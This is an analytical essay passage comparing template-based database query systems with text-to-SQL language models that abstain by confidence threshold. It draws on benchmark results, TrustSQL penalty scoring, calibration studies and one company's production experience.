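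### When familiar words change their meaning

Systems like Wu's or PRECISE can always decide whether a request is in their domain, no matter how much the mix of requests changes. A retina camera has no comparable test for whether a patient belongs to the population studied in the trial.

But an approved template can become wrong when the data behind it change. Suppose a company records returned phones in a separate table, then starts entering them as negative sales. In the first week after the change, it sells 1,000 phones and takes back 80. The question "How many phones did we sell?" still matches its template, the user confirms it, and the query runs, but the answer is 920 instead of 1,000.

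Covariate shift excludes this case by definition, so the certificates of Liu and colleagues would not cover it either. A threshold calibrated before the change has the same problem, because the labels used to calibrate it reflect the old meaning. The closest match in the 2026 experiments is the test in which the right option disappeared from the list while the request stayed the same.

Checking the data themselves helps. A rule that sales can't be negative would have stopped the first return, and a weekly comparison with the accounts would have found the missing 80 phones. Such checks cover only the changes somebody thought of. Statistical monitoring of the values can supplement them, much as the mix of chosen options revealed a change that no single request could. However, its alarms are again estimates.

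### What evidence would settle it

The experiments above create a shift by switching or reweighting benchmarks, and the road and clinic cases include no threshold system for comparison. To settle the dispute, someone would have to run both kinds of system on the same live requests for many months, through changes not staged for the test. Reviewers would grade a random sample of all requests, including the declined ones, because Kotte's proof shows how little one can learn from the released answers alone.

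The main measurement would be the number of wrong answers the system releases between a change and the first alarm or refusal. Audits can detect a large change with few labels. If an operator grades 100 released answers and raises an alarm if ten or more are wrong, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% when the true error rate is 5%, and the chance of missing a rise to 20% is about 0.2%. But if the system releases 10,000 answers between audits, about 2,000 wrong ones may reach users before the alarm at that 20% error rate.

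If regular audits kept a threshold's errors near its target through such changes, and the threshold let the system answer more requests than templates can, the case for declared domains would be limited to uses where even a few hundred errors are too many. That case would be stronger if most of the damage came from requests that a written list would have rejected. The test should also include errors on requests that matched the list after the data had changed, because those would be evidence against declared domains.

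## How the two approaches compare on questions put to databases

Even when the boundary of a declared domain holds, users get no answer to requests outside it. The second point of dispute is whether visible refusals are worth that drawback. Questions put to databases are a good test because people have built both kinds of system for them. One kind uses templates like Wu's. The other is text-to-SQL, in which a language model writes a new query for each question and a confidence score may determine whether the user sees the result.

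### A wrong query still returns a number

In *TrustSQL*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) describe a question about the average "attendance capacity" of an orchestra's shows. The database recorded each show's attendance but not its capacity. The system wrote a query for the average attendance, which returned 1,326.4. GPT-4o had checked both the question and the query and accepted them.

Every part of the query was valid, so the database returned 1,326 rather than the error message it would have given for a column that doesn't exist. That is a believable capacity for a concert hall, and a user who can't read SQL has no reason to doubt it. PRECISE should decline this question, because it has to account for every word and nothing in the database matches "capacity".

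### Scores on business databases

Early results on large business databases were poor. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from real industrial applications. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 91.2% on the original Spider benchmark. Its databases often have over 1,000 columns, and a solution can take more than 100 lines of SQL. On BEAVER, a 2024 benchmark drawn from companies' private query logs, models scored close to zero. According to Wu, giving the models the correct tables and columns raised the best score only to a few per cent. He took the results on both benchmarks as belated support for his choice of templates.

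That support is weaker now. By the end of May 2026, the top score on the leaderboard of XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* was 90.3%. That score is for Spider 2.0-Snow, which supplies prepared documentation. The maintainers have since removed the original version. The change of version probably explains little of the rise, since o1-preview with the benchmark's own agent scores only 23.6% on Snow.

The labels are a bigger problem. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found annotation errors in 62.8% of the Snow examples they audited. If that rate holds for the whole set, a system that scores 90% must have matched the reference answers on flawed examples making up at least half the set. The maintainers have also published the reference answers, so developers can tune their systems to them.

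Even if the 90% figure is accurate, users can't tell which 10% of the answers are wrong. The leaderboard also gives no credit for declining to answer, so it doesn't measure how well a system recognises questions it can't answer.

### How the penalty changes which system is better

Half of the test questions in TrustSQL have no correct query, because the database lacks the information, the task is beyond SQL or the answer requires outside knowledge. A system scores 1 for a correct query or for declining an unanswerable question, 0 for declining an answerable one, and −c for any wrong answer. The final score is the average, so with c = 10, one wrong answer cancels ten right ones.

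This comparison uses two of the systems that Lee and colleagues tested on 952 questions about flights. In both, GPT-4o screens the questions and GPT-3.5 writes the queries. In the second, GPT-4o also checks each finished query. The published scores imply the following counts.

| System | Right answers | Wrong answers | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
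| Question filter | 376 | 87 | 19 | 470 |
| Question filter and query check | 43 | 3 | 430 | 476 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 476 | 476 |

The next table shows their scores as the penalty grows.

| Penalty c | Question filter | Question filter and query check | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.9% | 54.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 53.6% | 50% |
| 10 | −2.5% | 51.4% | 50% |
| 20 | −93.9% | 48.2% | 50% |

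The query check prevented 84 errors but also removed 333 correct answers, about four for each error prevented. The system without the check is better when the penalty c is below about 3.9, and the system with it is better above that. Once c exceeds about 14, declining every question beats both. These models are old and current ones would do better, but an operator would still have to choose a penalty before saying which system is better. According to *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), this score later became the official measure of a 2024 competition on querying hospital records.

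The same scoring can weigh Wu's refusals against a model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers all of 100 answerable questions and gets 85 right, while a set of templates answers only some of them but makes no mistakes. The model scores 85 − 15c. The templates score better when c exceeds about 1.7 if they cover 60 questions, or about 3.7 if they cover 30. With a model that gets 95 right, the break-even points rise to 7 and 13. A more accurate model therefore weakens the case for templates, but doesn't remove it where one wrong figure can do a lot of damage.

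### What thresholds achieve for queries

That comparison assumes the model answers everything, but an operator can also withhold queries the model is unsure of. Somov and Tutubalina (2025) measured how well this works in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*. For most of their models, they scored each query by its most uncertain token, on the view that a query is only as good as its weakest part. A simple classifier then accepted or rejected the query based on that score. The table gives three of their results, with correct answers as a share of all requests.

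| Model and test | Right answers before rejection | Wrong queries caught | Right answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, hospital records | 71% | 92% | 63% |
| T5-3B, unfamiliar databases | 71% | 82% | 27% |
| GPT-4 system, unfamiliar databases | 77% | 98% | 19% |

On hospital records, where the test questions resembled the training data more closely, the classifier caught most wrong answers and rejected few correct ones. On unfamiliar databases or new forms of query, users got only one or two correct answers for every five requests. A company whose tables and questions change slowly is closer to the first case, and templates also work well for such a company.

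Somov and Tutubalina also found that the classifier was better at catching queries written for unanswerable questions than wrong queries written for answerable ones. Templates already reject many unanswerable questions without a score, so a threshold is most useful where it is least reliable, on answerable questions that have no template. Longer queries didn't get noticeably worse scores, so complexity alone was not a warning sign.

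Newer scores have not solved the problem. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) combined the judgements of GPT-4o and Claude, which often made different errors, into one score. With a target error rate of 30%, the system using this score answered 27% of questions and got 24% of those wrong. The study suggests that a tighter guarantee would need a better query writer or more calibration data, rather than another score.

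### Guaranteeing the tables but not the query

In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) move the decision earlier, to schema linking, the step where their system lists the tables and columns it will need before writing a query. The model's probabilities were close to 1 for right and wrong tables alike, so they couldn't be used to detect errors. The researchers instead trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to detect the token at which the list first goes wrong. They calibrated the classifiers with conformal prediction, which guarantees an average detection rate of at least 80% at their chosen settings.

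On BIRD, a benchmark with large and untidy databases, the model picked exactly the right tables for 79.7% of questions. When allowed to abstain, it declined 32% of questions and was right on 98.9% of the rest. It would have got about 40% of the declined questions right.

The system can also ask a person whether a table or column is relevant. With this help, it found the right tables for 96.9% of questions and the right columns for 96.0%. In a small user study, ten students with no SQL experience gave answers nearly as useful as those of ten students who knew SQL, though their accuracy dropped to 89% on the columns in the hardest questions. This suggests that people can help build a query even if they don't know enough SQL to check it.

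But the finished queries were right only about 65% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers supplied a perfect list of tables and columns, so better schema linking could improve accuracy very little. The guarantee covers schema linking, not the final answer the user relies on. Chen and colleagues also assume that future questions resemble the training data.

### Who decides that a query is right?

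A threshold on the finished query avoids this gap, but it requires calibration queries labelled as right or wrong. Benchmarks usually assign these labels by running each query and a reference query on one database and comparing the results. Suppose a user asks for customers who ordered in 2025, and the model's query omits the year. If the test database contains only orders from 2025, both queries return the same list, and the benchmark labels the wrong query as correct.

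Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. Their system sampled 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result and used the share in the largest group as its confidence score. They used conformal risk control to set a threshold, aiming for a joint risk of at most 10%. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the joint risk was 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for the other.

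Comparing results on several databases is a stricter test, but it doesn't solve the problem. The experts judged that 15% to 18% of the answers that passed this test were wrong, as were only about 37% of those that failed it. Some correct answers failed because the reference query was faulty, which Liu and colleagues estimate was the case for 17.5% of the questions.

The conformal method limited the risk as measured by the labels it received, but those labels did not match what users had asked. Wrong labels are the statistical counterpart of a badly written template, and correcting either requires someone who knows the data to compare questions with queries by hand. A template author has to do this for every template, while a calibration set needs a few hundred labelled queries for the whole system. However, a correct template protects every user who asks its question, while correct labels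 only make the average error rate accurate.

### Two years in production

The structural approach has much less evidence from real use. Wu built his templates at Apple for sales staff who asked about retail stores. His team spent about a year on the core of the system, which then ran for roughly two years. He published no figures for accuracy, coverage or use because he limited his account to the design. He also regrets that his team never counted how many requests ended in a direct answer, a further question or a list of alternatives, which would have shown how often the system failed to help.

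The team also built two systems in which a model wrote the query. For the first, they fine-tuned a language model on tens of thousands of question-and-query pairs that the template system had produced during normal use. This system worked acceptably on common questions, but nothing distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, so the team never deployed it.

The second was an agent that used tools to look up the official names of stores and to convert dates such as "three days ago" into the company's fiscal calendar. It then wrote and ran an SQL query. The agent eventually replaced the templates, although it was slower and could handle the same question differently on different days.

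### Why did the agent win?

Wu argues that this replacement supports his design because the agent left the arithmetic to the database and kept a record of its tool calls. In his view, the company chose the successor that preserved what the templates were meant to protect, even though an alternative had broader coverage.

His own comparison of the three systems contradicts the last point. He rates the agent's coverage as the broadest, but lists its typical failure as a fluent wrong answer, the same as for the fine-tuned model. The point about arithmetic is also weaker than it looks, because a database can add up a column perfectly after a model has picked the wrong one. Since the agent wrote the query, it could change the value the user received, which breaks Wu's rule that a component able to invent things must never change that value.

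The other reading is that users needed more answers than the templates could give. That fits the move to the agent at least as well, but Wu's account doesn't establish it either. The agent also handled several languages and date formats better, and it may have been easier to maintain than thousands of templates. Wu doesn't report the refusal rate before the change or the error rate after it, which would help to decide between these explanations. The history shows that a template system can serve a business for two years, but not that its users preferred refusals to occasional errors.

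### When refusing is the better choice

Wu himself limits the design to cases that meet three conditions:

1. Users can't or won't inspect the query, so they take the answer as fact.
2. The same few kinds of question keep coming back with different details.
3. A wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

Wu's counterexample is an analyst investigating something odd in data she knows well. Each of her questions depends on the last answer, so a fixed list would rarely contain the next one. She reads SQL and checks what she gets. A system that offers her four other questions only slows her down, and Wu says a generative assistant is strictly better for her.

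That is probably right about the templates, but people may be worse at checking than it implies. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) tested 20 people who knew SQL. With a language-model interface they were 31% faster than when writing queries by hand, but they got 46% of the queries right instead of 64%. The sample was too small to rule out chance. Their reported satisfaction was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Wu's analyst may catch more errors because she knows her data better than these participants did, but being able to read a query doesn't guarantee that she will notice what is wrong with it.

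TrustSQL's penalty expresses the third condition as a number. The second condition determines how much the templates can cover, so the second and third have to be considered together. A team could estimate both before building anything by sorting a few hundred past questions into types and asking what harm the last few wrong figures had caused.

### Templates first, a model for the rest

If errors have serious consequences but many questions are new, Wu recommends a hybrid in which templates handle the requests that match them and a model handles the rest. This routing doesn't need a confidence score because it depends on whether a template matches. The system can then use a calibrated threshold to decide which of the model's answers to release.

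The operator has to calibrate that threshold on only the requests that match no template. Suppose 600 of 1,000 requests match templates, and a model would get 2% of those wrong. Of its answers to the other 400, 200 pass the threshold, and 30% of these are wrong. The model's error rate over all 800 answers would be 9%, which would appear to meet a 10% target. But in the hybrid, templates handle the 600 easy requests, so 30% of the answers users get from the model are wrong. Each new template also removes some common questions from the model's share, which can make the old threshold unreliable.

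Now suppose the operator recalibrates, and the threshold releases 100 of the leftover answers, with 10 errors. If the templates are correct, the hybrid gives 700 answers, of which 10 (1.4%) are wrong. Wu's guarantees about figures, confirmation and auditing still apply to the template answers, but users who receive one of the other 100 have only the average error rate of 10%.

The hybrid system can no longer guarantee that its remaining failures will be visible refusals. For example, a template system would refuse the question about attendance capacity, but the hybrid passes it to the model, which may answer with the average attendance. To prevent this, Wu suggests refusing requests that can't be expressed at all and using the threshold only for those that can be expressed but have no template. To tell the two apart, the system needs both the list of templates and a list of what the database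 contains, much like PRECISE's lexicon.

Users also need to know which kind of answer they have received, and Wu regards this as an open problem. Showing a sales manager how the system interpreted her question may be more useful than a label such as "unverified", which may not mean much to her. *SQLucid* (2024) explains a generated query in ordinary language and lets the user correct the explanation. In its user study, participants completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 67% and 56% with two earlier tools. Those with little SQL experience did about as well as experts. Such an explanation can help people find errors, but it doesn't restore the guarantee that a template author has checked the query in advance.

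### How often would users notice?

The case for visible refusals still lacks the study that Wu suggested, which would count how often users notice a wrong answer. Accuracy figures can't replace that count, because the harm done by a system that is wrong 10% of the time depends on how many of its errors users catch.

The closest existing studies, *SQLucid* and *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), gave people tools for finding and repairing mistakes in generated queries. Neither study included a system that declines to answer, and participants told to look for errors are likely to find more of them than a manager who wants one figure before a meeting.

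Wu's test should use people who can't read SQL. Some would use templates and others would use a model with a threshold. Both systems should contain known errors, such as a template that points to the wrong column. The researchers would count how many wrong figures each group accepted, how many right ones it rejected and how many tasks it finished. They would need roughly 90 wrong answers in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 30% from one of 50%, and more if a few participants saw most of them.

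They would also have to follow what people do after a refusal. Wu assumes that a refusal causes a delay, such as a two-day wait for an analyst. If some users instead guess or add up two overlapping figures, any resulting errors should count against the system that refused.
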